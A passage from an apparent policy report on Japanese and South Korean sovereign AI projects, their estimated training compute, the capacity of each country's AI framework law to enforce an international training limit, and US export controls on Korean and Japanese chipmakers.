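Critics think the two programmes duplicate each other. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, argues that once a Korean frontier model exists, companies and public bodies will prefer it to the winners of the older contest. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points out that the older project was itself an attempt to build a frontier model by the standards of its time. He wants the government to say what the new programme should achieve and how long it should take, and to avoid paying twice for datasets and other resources. Lee (2026) reports both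 views in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. The timing is also awkward, because the frontier competition was due to open before the older one had finished.

Bae responds that industry does not always need a huge model. A factory or a bank may prefer one that is cheaper, faster, more secure or better at a particular job. The ministry therefore wants the older project to concentrate on models for practical use while the frontier programme pursues the highest performance.

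This is a good argument for having models of different sizes, but a weaker one for paying separate groups to develop them. Companies often make small models by training them on the answers of their large ones, so a single frontier team could probably supply both.

The programme's history also supports the critics. Bae told lawmakers that the ministry had first considered giving the frontier work to the two winners of the older contest. It chose an open competition because giving so many GPUs to firms already in the scheme might have looked like favouritism. The new programme would provide at least 10,000, compared with about 1,000 per company in the older one. The fairness concern is reasonable, but it does not show that South Korea needs two sets of model developers.

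The overlap might be useful in a bargain with Washington. If the limit were high enough, Seoul could give up the frontier programme and keep the older project as its fallback. It also has a 250 billion won scheme to offer the public chatbots and other AI services built on Korean models, with capacity for about ten million users a day. The government could then truthfully say that South Korea still had its own AI. It would be much harder to win domestic support for a limit that ended both programmes.

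### Japan's bet on robots

Japan was supporting AI development well before its current project. From 2024, the industry ministry's GENIAC programme subsidised computing for companies and researchers training their own models. The subsidies were small by 2026 standards.

On 30 June 2026 the ministry selected a group that included SoftBank for a much larger project, with up to 1 trillion yen in support, according to News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*. The money goes to Noetra, a new company whose core shareholders are SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda. In all, 44 companies and organisations have invested in it, many of them manufacturers. Engineers from the start-up Preferred Networks are helping to build the model, with support from AIST, a national research institute.

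Noetra receives 387.3 billion yen (about $2.4 billion) for fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027. Funding is capped at 1 trillion yen (about $6.2 billion) over five years, and further money depends on progress (Chen, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*, 2026). Noetra and AIST plan to release a first model as early as this fiscal year and an improved version each year after (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project*, 2026). The annual reviews let the government stop with more than half of the money unspent, and would give it a convenient time to change course if an agreement on AI required it.

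The ministry chose physical AI, which controls robots and other machines, over another general chatbot. Japan's large manufacturers can supply data from real production lines, and its ageing population is making workers scarce. The government wants 10 million AI-equipped robots at work in more than a dozen sectors by 2040, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026). Noetra's chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, has called the project a "last chance" for Japan, as Stan (2026) reports in *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan*.

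Focusing on robots seems sensible for a country that is far behind in chatbots, though success is far from certain because American and Chinese companies are developing models for robots too. This focus might also be harder to maintain under a limit on frontier AI than it first appears, given the plan in NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026).

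Noetra will begin with a reasoning model that handles language, follows instructions and serves as the core of AI agents. By fiscal 2028 it wants a model that works with text, images, video and audio together. By fiscal 2030 it aims for a model that understands physical space well enough to be used in the real world. The first two stages are general-purpose AI, which a limit would cover if the training runs were large enough.

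Japan could try to keep the niche without building the underlying general-purpose model itself. An American company might supply that model, and Noetra could then train it further on data from Japanese factories. This would probably be cheaper, and Japan might get better robots sooner. But manufacturers would have to trust the arrangement with some of their most valuable data, and Japan's robots would depend on a foreign supplier for every major upgrade. Holding the weights in Japan would do more to protect the data than to reduce that dependence.

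### How much training the new chips allow

Whether a limit would affect these projects depends largely on how much training compute their chips can provide. That is roughly the number of GPUs multiplied by the peak speed of each, the fraction of that speed achieved in training, and the training time in seconds.

Suppose all 10,000 of South Korea's Vera Rubin GPUs work on one training run for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at 30% of their peak speed. GPUs fall short of their peak because they spend much of a run waiting for data or for each other. The peak depends on how precisely the chips store numbers. Developers can save time by using fewer bits for each number, but this may reduce the quality of training. The speeds below are Nvidia's approximate figures for one Rubin GPU.

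| Bits per number | Peak operations per second, per GPU | Total over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 0.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 8 | 17.5 × 10¹⁵ | 4.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 4 | 35 × 10¹⁵ | 8.2 × 10²⁶ |

The 8-bit figure is a reasonable middle estimate, as some leading developers already train largely in that format. It is about four times the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that South Korea's AI law uses to identify models for extra safety duties. The cluster would pass that threshold in about 22 days. A training run at the full 8-bit figure would use about 20 times as much compute as outside estimates give for GPT-4, and would be comparable to estimates for the largest runs of 2025.

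In practice the programme would probably fall short of this estimate, because developers need many GPUs for experiments, some runs fail, and the ministry might divide the chips between several companies. A run longer than 90 days would raise the total. The estimate is still good enough to tell which of the proposed limits would matter.

At the 8-bit speed, the Korean cluster would reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in a little over five hours. It would take about 220 days to reach 10²⁷, so South Korea could accept a ceiling at that level and still carry out most of its plans for 2027. Even the older project would exceed the lowest ceiling, because a thousand B200s at the same 30% could perform roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations in six months, 20 times what the MIRI draft allows for a single run.

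Japan's plans are larger. Noetra intends to install about 27,500 Rubin GPUs in a data centre of roughly 140 megawatts, according to *Japan to buy Nvidia Rubin chips to build an AI for robots* (2026). On the same assumptions, these GPUs would deliver about 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, slightly more than the highest of the proposed ceilings. At the price per GPU in South Korea's budget, they would cost nearly $8 billion, which is more than all the promised public support, so Noetra would need a lower price or a good deal of private money.

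So Japan's project could exceed a limit by more than South Korea's, although its aim sounds narrower, but it would do so later. Noetra plans to start building in April 2027 and to begin operating the new GPUs in June 2028. Until then it will use computers run by providers in Japan. By mid-2028, a fixed limit of 10²⁷ operations per training run may stop Japan from training even models that are well behind the frontier.

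### Sovereign models on American chips

Both countries plan to train their sovereign models on Nvidia processors, whose export Washington can restrict. They are trying to reduce this dependence. South Korea is funding the development of AI chips, and Upstage is working with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer. But neither government is waiting for domestic chips before building a large cluster.

Even models trained on Nvidia's chips would give Japan and South Korea some independence. Once the chips are in the country, either government can train a model and keep running it even if the United States blocks further sales. They would depend on the United States again when the hardware wears out or falls too far behind. The United States also depends on South Korea, because Nvidia needs its high-bandwidth memory.

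Washington could therefore obstruct both projects without any agreement by delaying the chips. That would be hostile treatment of an ally and would cost Nvidia sales, but both governments must know it is possible. The threat would be strongest before the chips are delivered. Afterwards, the United States would have to offer something in return for restraint, and the ally would have investors and engineers with a stake in continuing the project.

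Under an agreement to limit training, South Korea and Japan could still use their GPUs to run finished models, including American ones, for companies and public services. They could keep their data centres, so the limit would cost them considerably less than the amounts budgeted.

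## The two framework laws and whether they could carry a limit

If Japan or South Korea accepted a limit on AI training, its government would have to enforce it on every developer in the country, including SoftBank in Japan and LG in South Korea. Both countries have passed a general AI law since late 2024, but neither parliament had such a limit in mind. South Korea's law would be easier to adapt because it already identifies some models by their training compute.

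### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament approved its framework law in May 2025, and all of it was in force by 1 September, according to the OECD. The official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), has 28 articles, most of them about helping the AI industry grow. One of the law's basic principles is to keep the ability to research and develop AI in Japan, partly for national security. A Cabinet Office outline says that Japan was lagging in AI and that many citizens were worried about it.

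The law created an AI Strategic Headquarters, which consists of the prime minister, as chair, and every other minister. The headquarters drafts an AI Basic Plan for the cabinet to adopt. The current plan's first principle is to promote innovation while mitigating risks. The headquarters can request documents and explanations from public bodies. It can also "ask for necessary cooperation" from private companies if it finds this particularly necessary, but it cannot compel them to cooperate.

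Article 7 is more strongly worded, but it covers only measures to promote AI research and use, and the law contains no penalties. It says companies that develop or use AI in their business "must cooperate" with those measures. If a ministry cited Article 7 to ask a company to hold off on a training run, the company could refuse without facing any sanction under the Act.

Japan could still act on a limit quickly, if only informally. Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines that follow the general sense of international norms, so a limit that many states had agreed to could be added directly to them. Noetra would have good reason to follow the guidelines, because the industry ministry could make the limit a condition of its next payment to the company. The ministry would have much less influence over a company that trained models with its own money.

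### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed its law in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes it as a less strict version of the European Union's AI Act, without the European list of banned practices. Much of the South Korean law is about promoting AI, including through support for data centres, start-ups and training data.

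The law places two sets of duties on companies that offer AI to the public. The first covers "high-impact AI", defined as systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas. These include energy, medical devices, hiring and loans, as translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Providers must manage the risks, keep a human in charge and explain the results as far as they can. The science ministry has read the definition so narrowly that the government knew of no domestic service that met it when the law took effect, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The second set, on transparency, requires companies to tell users when a product runs on high-impact or generative AI, and to label what generative AI produces.

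Article 32 matters most for a limit on training. It covers AI systems whose total training compute reaches a threshold that the government sets by decree, currently 10²⁶ operations. Under the decree, a system is covered only if it also uses state-of-the-art technology and its risks could broadly and significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. The developer must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the ministry.

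According to Park, no Korean model had reached the threshold by early 2026. Park cites estimates of 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4. One may soon do so, since the cluster planned for South Korea's frontier programme could pass 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks. The science ministry enforces Article 32, and the first Korean developer to come under it may well be one that the ministry is also paying to train the model.

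Large foreign AI companies must appoint a representative in South Korea, for example if they averaged at least a million users there in the last quarter of the previous year. The representative submits the safety results for the company's largest models, according to the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim. The ministry thus has someone to contact about an American model, but little influence over how the company trains it.

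If the Ministry of Science and ICT suspects a breach, it can investigate and order the company to correct or stop it. Fines go up to 30 million won, about $20,000. In November 2025 the ministry announced that it would not impose fines for at least a year after the law took effect. Investigations are also on hold, except in serious cases such as a death or a human rights abuse.

### What changed during 2026

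The first amendments to South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January and July 2026, mostly added promotional measures. They make it easier for public bodies to buy AI products and provide support for people who have difficulty using AI. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes a draft decree that includes job seekers, farmers and fishers in this group.

Companies have spent the year trying to work out what the law requires of them. The ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September, 212 of them about transparency (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*).

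Lawmakers proposed nine further amendments between 22 June and 3 August (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). Two would relax or clarify the labelling rules. The most relevant to a limit is a bill by Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party, now in opposition. It would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. This might be the beginning of a licensing system, depending on what "manage" came to mean. The bill was still at an early stage in August.

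If South Korea adopted a limit, it would probably do so by amending the Basic Act. Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the presidential council on AI strategy, said in November that every ministry's AI legislation would be built around the Act, according to *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”* (조, 2026).

### A duty above a threshold and a ban above it

The 10²⁶ threshold in South Korean law triggers duties but does not cap training. Under Article 32, a Korean company could train a model with 4 × 10²⁶ operations as long as it managed the risks and reported to the ministry. Under an international ceiling of 10²⁶, it would have to stop a quarter of the way through, however careful it had been.

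The government could lower the threshold to 10²⁴ by decree, without parliament's approval. More companies might then have to assess risks and write reports, but no training run would become illegal.

The decree's extra conditions include being state of the art, so Article 32 may no longer cover a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2028. That is sensible for a safety duty, since regulators have little reason to worry about models that everyone has overtaken. Under an international limit, though, other states would want a compute threshold that South Korea couldn't loosen by deciding that the state of the art had moved on.

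Article 32 would still save some work, because a ban would need the same measurements of training compute. Developers near the threshold have to track their compute, and a draft ministry notice sets out ways to measure it and deadlines for reporting, according to the American law firm Baker Botts.

### Could either government enforce a limit today?

To enforce a limit on training, a government needs at least a definition of what is limited, reports from developers, a right to inspect, the power to stop a training run, and penalties large enough to deter violations. The table shows how much of this each law provides.

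| Needed for a limit | Japan's AI Promotion Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the limited activity | No; "AI-related technology" is very broad | Partly; a compute threshold, with two further conditions |
| Reporting | No | Partly; results of safety measures, but no request for permission before training |
| Inspection | No | Partly; the ministry can investigate suspected breaches of existing duties |
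| Power to stop a run | No | Only where the run breaches an existing duty |
| Penalties | No | Fines of up to 30 million won |

Neither government could enforce a limit under its present law. Japan would have to write nearly everything from scratch. South Korea has begun on each part, but the gaps are larger than they may appear from the table.

The Korean law applies to businesses that develop AI and provide it to others, or that offer products and services based on it. On a plain reading, it would not cover a company that trained a very large model and used it only internally. It also exempts AI built solely for defence or national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. These exclusions make sense in a law meant to protect users, but a limit on training would have to cover both kinds of model, which could be the most capable in the country.

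Inspection would also have to change. Korean officials can investigate a suspected breach, but enforcing a limit would require routine checks to find training runs that nobody suspects. Some proposals call for foreign inspectors, but neither law gives them a right to enter a data centre.

The maximum fine is less than a tenth of the budgeted cost of a single GPU in the planned frontier cluster. A limit would need much larger fines, and probably the power to cut off a cluster's electricity or seize its chips, as well as criminal penalties for people who deliberately broke it.

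All this would take new legislation, which is normal when a state accepts an international limit. Japan, for example, passed a law in 1995 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, with reporting duties, inspections and criminal penalties. Both parliaments would normally have to approve a treaty of this kind, and they could pass the enforcing law at the same time. The difficulty is more likely to be political than legal. South Korea's Basic Act took about five years to get from a government strategy to a vote, and an earlier version lapsed after civil society groups and the national human rights commission objected.

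In the meantime, both governments could refuse to pay for any training run above the limit. For the next year or two, this may matter more than anything in the two laws, because few other organisations in either country could afford such a run.

### What the AI safety institutes can examine

Both countries have an AI safety institute that tests models and advises on how to make them safer. Japan's opened in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. It has published guides on evaluating AI systems and on red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. The AI Promotion Act does not mention the institute or give it any powers.

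South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 within a state electronics research institute, and Article 12 of the Basic Act gives it a legal basis. It was responsible for drafting the ministry's guideline on Article 32 and is building a national system for evaluating AI safety, according to 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*. The ministry holds the power to investigate companies, so the institute would need either the ministry's help or the developer's voluntary cooperation to obtain a model.

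Neither institute checks how much compute is used in training, which is what a training limit would need most. Tests on a finished model can show what it can do, but they reveal little about how much compute went into it. Inspectors would have to count chips and review electricity records and training logs, ideally during the training run.

The institutes could help indirectly. If a company declared a small training run but the model performed like one trained with a hundred times as much compute, the institute's tests would expose the mismatch. The company might have lied about the run, trained the model on a stronger model's answers, or found a better training method, but the mismatch would still be a good reason to send inspectors.

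Money is also a constraint. South Korea's science ministry planned to spend less than 30 billion won (about $22 million) on AI safety and trust in 2027, compared with more than 6 trillion won on performance and infrastructure (박, 2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*). An inspection system for large data centres would probably need its own budget.

### What laws that put promotion first imply

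The simplest reading of the two laws is that neither government wants to hold AI back. The Future of Privacy Forum calls Japan's law "innovation-first" in the title of *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*. South Korea's official AI plan for 2026 to 2028 aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers (국가인공지능전략위원회, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획*, 2026).

In September 2026 the heads of several leading American developers backed the idea of slowing frontier AI so that safety work could catch up. Science Minister Bae replied in a post that South Korea was in no position to slow down, and that slowing means something quite different for a country that is ahead than for one that is trying to catch up, according to 안 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'"*. He also called for brakes that work.

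Japan and South Korea passed these laws when nobody was offering them anything to forgo frontier AI, so the laws are good evidence of what the two governments do without an offer and weaker evidence of how they would respond to one. Bae's complaint was partly about fairness between leaders and followers, and compensation might partly address it.

There is also a case that a limit could be added to these framework laws. Japan's government is legally required to review its Act in light of international trends and to take part in writing international norms. In South Korea, the ministry used its guidelines to soften much of the Basic Act, but according to Park it left the frontier safety duties largely as parliament intended. Kim Sung-won's bill suggests that some conservatives would go further.

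But those duties were easy to leave alone while they applied to no Korean company, and there is already some pressure to revisit them. Park wants the government to reconsider the 10²⁶ threshold because models now owe much of their ability to compute used after training. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists "blunt regulatory triggers" among the Act's flaws. How South Korea would treat a limit will be clearer when its own frontier programme approaches the threshold. The ministry could then apply Article 32 to a project it is paying for, or raise the threshold.

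## Chipmakers between US export controls and Chinese customers

Neither Japan nor South Korea limits AI training by law, but since 2022 the United States has restricted what their chip companies can do in China. The companies' experience is probably the best current evidence of how the United States treats allies when its security policy costs them money, and of how much an ally gains from being useful to it.

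The United States needs these companies for its AI industry, and they need the United States because their factories run on American equipment and software. But China is one of their largest markets, and Samsung and SK hynix have some of their biggest factories there. The companies therefore bear some of the cost when the United States restricts technology exports to China.

### How American rules reach foreign factories

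The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls. Its most basic power is over goods that leave the United States. For example, a supplier normally needs a US licence to ship an American etching machine to Samsung's factory in Xi'an, in central China, even though Samsung is South Korean.

The foreign direct product rule extends US law to certain goods that companies make abroad with American technology, software or equipment. For example, SK hynix needs an American licence to sell a stack of high-bandwidth memory made in South Korea to a company in Shanghai if the stack is on the controlled list. The rule applies even though the stack never passes through the United States, because the factory uses American machines. Almost every advanced chip factory does, so the rule is very hard to avoid.

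Since October 2022, US law has also required American citizens and residents to have a licence to support advanced chip production in China. Chipmaking machines need constant maintenance, so losing the engineers can hurt a factory almost as much as losing access to new machines.

Validated end user (VEU) status exempts a factory from some of these controls. The US government approves a named factory once, and suppliers can then ship it the agreed items without a licence for each shipment. The programme dates from 2007, and a committee from several US departments decides which factories qualify.

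### Three Korean factories in China

Samsung and SK hynix make their HBM in South Korea. Their large plants in China make ordinary memory: DRAM, which holds data while a computer uses it, and NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off. The shares below are approximate, and published estimates for SK hynix's plants vary.

| Plant | Product | Importance to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Xi'an | NAND | About 40% of its NAND |
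| SK hynix, Wuxi | DRAM | Roughly 40% of its DRAM |
| SK hynix, Dalian | NAND | Perhaps a fifth or more of its NAND; the only NAND plant of its US subsidiary, Solidigm |

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to factories in China that made advanced chips. For NAND memory, "advanced" meant chips with 128 or more layers of memory cells, which store more data in the same area than chips with fewer layers. The rules were aimed at Chinese chipmakers, but Samsung's and SK hynix's plants in China were advanced enough to be covered too. Washington gave the two companies a one-year exemption, then expanded their validated end-user (VEU) status in October 2023. According to *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026), this effectively let SK hynix bring in American equipment indefinitely.

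The indefinite arrangement had been in place for less than two years when the Commerce Department announced plans to end it in August 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) describes the arrangement as a Biden-era loophole. The department reasoned in part that no American-owned factory in China had the same privilege. It said it would license equipment to keep existing factories running, but not to expand or upgrade them.

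The formal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), took effect on 31 December. The bureau estimated that suppliers would have to file another 1,000 licence applications a year, each taking about half an hour. That estimate covers only the time spent on forms, and a company planning a factory years ahead would worry much more about whether the applications would be approved.

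Washington then softened the change by granting both companies an annual licence for 2026 just before the old status expired, as The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* reports. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC received one for its Nanjing plant and said it would not need separate licences for each supplier, according to *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China* (Cao, 2025). Annual licences therefore seem to keep much of the convenience of VEU status. The main differences are that they limit quantities and that Washington can reconsider them every year. In early November 2026, SK hynix was still negotiating its permits for 2027.

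### The factory that SK hynix did not build

SK hynix also wanted a licence to fill an empty cleanroom at Dalian with new machines. It argued that this was not an expansion because the building already existed. American officials considered it an expansion, and in the ordinary sense of the word it probably was, since the plant would make more chips.

In return, Solidigm could offer its plan to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in New York state, which it wanted to fund partly with profits from Dalian. Its executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times between late August and early November, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The officials wanted the New York plants but would not approve the Chinese machines, although they never formally refused.

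Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) reports that Solidigm dropped the New York plan on 4 December. A spokesperson for the state's governor blamed the Trump administration. The licence was one problem, but NAND prices had also started to fall and one forecaster expected a glut in 2027, so SK hynix might have had second thoughts anyway. Still, it offered Washington a very large investment in exchange for permission to grow in China, and did not get that permission.

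The ban on upgrades may be looser than the ban on expansion. *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진* (권, 2026) reports that Samsung is converting its Xi'an plant from roughly 200-layer NAND to 286-layer, and that SK hynix is moving its Dalian plant from 192 layers to 240 or more. Samsung says it is following US rules and adding no capacity. SK hynix reportedly has approval for up to 240 layers, but it isn't clear how much of either conversion Washington has licensed.

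The United States has an obvious reason to be flexible. The Chinese company YMTC raised its share of China's NAND market from 28% in 2025 to 38.5% in the second quarter of 2026, while both Korean companies lost ground. If the Korean companies' plants become obsolete, much of their business may go to YMTC, which would undermine a policy meant to hold back Chinese chipmaking.

Samsung and SK hynix have agreed to limit their expansion in China in return for subsidies under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 American law that supports domestic chip factories. Recipients may generally expand advanced production in China by no more than 5% over ten years. This is a small precedent for paid restraint in AI, because the companies could keep running the factories they had already built in China and were already planning the ones the subsidies support.

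### The limits on high-bandwidth memory

In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. The restriction covers stacks whose bandwidth per square millimetre exceeds a threshold, which was low enough to include all the HBM then in production. Under the foreign direct product rule, it also applies to stacks from South Korea.

Once a manufacturer has joined memory to a processor, the rules for the processor determine whether the product can go to China. A Chinese company can get Korean HBM inside an Nvidia processor that Washington has approved for sale, even if it could not buy the same memory directly from SK hynix. Washington may have good security reasons for this, because separate HBM would help Chinese companies build their own AI processors. But it also allows an American company to sell Korean memory in China that the Korean supplier cannot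 sell there directly.

Samsung had more to lose than SK hynix. By one press estimate, China provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024, while SK hynix sold most of its HBM to Nvidia. The rule came at a fairly good time even for Samsung, because the AI boom was creating other buyers. South Korea might have objected much more strongly in a slump. The restriction also gave Chinese memory companies another reason to develop their own HBM, so Samsung may not recover all of its Chinese customers if Washington ever lifts it.

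In November 2026 the United States narrowed a fast track in its export controls that chipmakers had used to process orders from chip designers in third countries. The change was meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies, as 이 reports, but it also affects Samsung's contract manufacturing business and Korean packaging firms.

### Japan's machines

Japan has had more control over its own restrictions. The United States reached an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands in early 2023, and that July Japan began to require licences for exports of 23 types of advanced chipmaking equipment, including machines for cleaning wafers, depositing thin films and etching circuits. The rules do not name China, but they make exporting easier to 42 friendly countries and territories that do not include it.

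Japanese sales to China then rose. China supplied about a quarter of Tokyo Electron's revenue in the year to March 2023 and about 44% in the following year. The share reached nearly half in the spring quarter of 2024 and was still above 40% for the year to March 2025. Screen Holdings, which makes cleaning machines, and Kokusai Electric, which makes equipment for depositing films, had similar surges.

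The controls may still have had an effect. They covered particular advanced machines, but Chinese chipmakers could buy Japanese equipment for older kinds of chips, and did so on a huge scale. Some also stocked up in case the rules tightened. Japan's restraint cost its companies little, at least in those years, because they gave up some sales of advanced machines to China but sold far more of other equipment there.

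American toolmakers complained that their Japanese and Dutch rivals could still sell and service machines that American firms could not. In 2024 Washington pressed both governments to match its rules more closely, including by limiting maintenance of machines already in China. Limiting maintenance worried Japan because a customer that couldn't get its machines repaired might never buy Japanese equipment again, even for chips that Japan was happy to help it make.

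Washington could also threaten to apply the foreign direct product rule to Japanese machines. Its new equipment rules of December 2024 exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands, but not from South Korea. This was probably because Japan and the Netherlands had adopted substantial equipment controls of their own, so the United States could leave licensing decisions to them.

Japan accepted export restrictions similar to those Washington wanted and in return kept the right to administer them, a modest but real benefit. If Washington asked its allies to limit AI training, Tokyo might well prefer the same arrangement, with Japanese officials enforcing a Japanese law, even if the limit itself came mostly from the United States.

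### Retaliation from China

China can also retaliate against neighbours that cooperate with Washington. In July 2023, after Japan had published its equipment controls, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in specialised chips and optical equipment. China produced nearly all of the world's raw gallium. It did not name a target, but the timing suggested that it was responding to the American, Japanese and Dutch controls. In 2024, as Tokyo considered limits on equipment servicing, Chinese officials reportedly warned that they might restrict more minerals. Toyota was among the companies worried about their supplies.

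China has also partly copied the American practice of applying export controls to foreign companies. The day after the United States restricted HBM, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and told companies in other countries not to pass Chinese supplies on to American buyers. A Japanese or Korean company could in principle break either country's law by selling to a customer in the other.

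China's measures against Japan in 2026 came from the dispute over Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan. In January China banned exports of dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) to the Japanese military and to anyone else whose use of the goods might strengthen that military. It also opened an anti-dumping investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas used to make chips. In February it barred dual-use exports to 20 Japanese organisations and put another 20 on a watch list.

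These measures had little to do with Japan's export controls, so Tokyo could not have avoided them by loosening those controls for Chinese chipmakers. If China is going to punish Japan over Taiwan anyway, Tokyo may see less additional harm in siding with Washington on technology.

When South Korea agreed to host an American missile defence system in 2016, China restricted group tourism and pressured Korean retailers, but it kept buying Korean memory chips because its electronics factories needed them. This is some of the better evidence that supplying something hard to replace can protect a country, although the protection covered only the chips. Lotte, the conglomerate that provided land for the system, had to close most of its Chinese supermarkets.

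China would have little reason to punish Japan for training fewer models under an agreement to forgo frontier AI, and might even welcome the change. It would be more likely to retaliate if the agreement also required Tokyo or Seoul to withhold more chips and chipmaking machines from Chinese buyers, as some of the proposals would.

### The case for Korean leverage

Both governments hope the United States will have to treat them well if it can't easily replace their companies. Draudt-Véjares and Lee (2026) make this case for South Korea in *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, arguing that the country can gain "embedded leverage" by tying itself closely to the American AI industry.

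Their argument starts with Nvidia's dependence on Korean HBM. Samsung also supplies memory for Google's AI processors. Korean companies are expanding into other parts of the industry too, such as memory for OpenAI's planned data centres and robots from Hyundai's subsidiary Boston Dynamics. American companies could eventually replace one component, but would find it harder to replace a group of suppliers that works at large scale across so many stages. That should help Seoul bargain for security commitments and access to advanced technology. Nvidia's promise in October 2025 to supply South Korea with 260,000 GPUs by 2030 may be a sign that this leverage works.

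The promise isn't very strong evidence, because Nvidia wants to sell GPUs anyway. A better test is whether Washington has given South Korea something it would rather have kept. Draudt-Véjares and Lee are fairly cautious. They write of "potential future bargaining power", describe the lead in memory as a near-term advantage, and warn that close alignment could leave South Korea locked into American systems, or without a reliable partner if the United States pulled back.

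Harold (2025), in *The Republic of Korea Is a Key Partner for the United States*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, also writes that South Korea can control inputs to the AI supply chain. This does not necessarily mean that South Korea could use that control against the United States, its main ally.

The history of the licences counts against the view that being indispensable is enough to secure good treatment from Washington. Samsung and SK hynix already dominated the HBM market when the US withdrew their validated end-user (VEU) status without first asking for public comment. South Korea was also negotiating over its large investment pledge at the time.

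Neither Seoul nor the companies are known to have threatened to withhold memory chips, so nobody really tested the leverage. But much of the appeal of being indispensable is that a country shouldn't have to make threats, because its partner will take the risk of a cutoff into account anyway.

Washington probably took South Korea's position into account up to a point. It gave the companies four months to adjust, replaced the exemption with annual licences, and seems to have allowed some upgrades. Closing the plants would have removed a lot of memory from the world market, including memory that American companies buy. South Korea's position therefore seems to have protected existing factories without winning permission to add to them. By analogy, under a new limit on AI clusters, Seoul might have a decent chance of keeping those it had already built, and a poorer chance of getting the limit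 raised to build larger ones.

The failed New York deal fits this pattern, but it is weaker evidence about HBM because NAND has more suppliers and SK hynix was offering an investment rather than threatening to withhold something. Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that Washington risks imposing heavy costs on the companies whose cooperation it needs. That may be true, and the United States did lose a factory, but it was apparently willing to take that risk to keep more machines out of China.

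Samsung and SK hynix behave as if they expect to comply with any further US controls. They are reportedly replacing some Chinese tools and materials in their supply chains in case the United States tightens its rules (Chen 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls*). This preparation is sensible, but it also makes tighter rules easier for Washington to impose.

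CSIS's *Export Nation or Ecosystem Power* raises a longer-term worry that South Korea's industrial excellence could prove "ultimately substitutable" unless its companies also control standards, interfaces and platforms. A company that sets the standard for a component can keep some influence after competitors learn to make it, even if it no longer makes the best version.

### When Japan restricted chip materials

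Japan used its leverage as a supplier in a 2019 dispute with South Korea. South Korea's Supreme Court had ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had forced to work during the Second World War, and Japan held that a 1965 treaty had settled such claims. In July 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports to South Korea of three materials: hydrogen fluoride, used to etch and clean chips; photoresists for the most advanced lithography; and fluorinated polyimide, used in displays. Tokyo said its concern was weak Korean export controls, but most observers linked the decision to the court rulings.

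Japan had chosen materials that South Korea needed to make chips, its biggest export. Japan supplied most of South Korea's photoresists and a large part of its high-purity hydrogen fluoride. These materials cost little compared with the chips that needed them, so Japan could in theory do great damage while losing few sales.

Japan continued to approve some shipments, and Korean chipmakers avoided any major halt in production by using their stocks and looking for other suppliers. The South Korean government did not give way on the court rulings. It put more money into domestic materials, filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization and threatened to end its military intelligence-sharing agreement with Japan. Korean consumers boycotted Japanese beer, cars and clothes.

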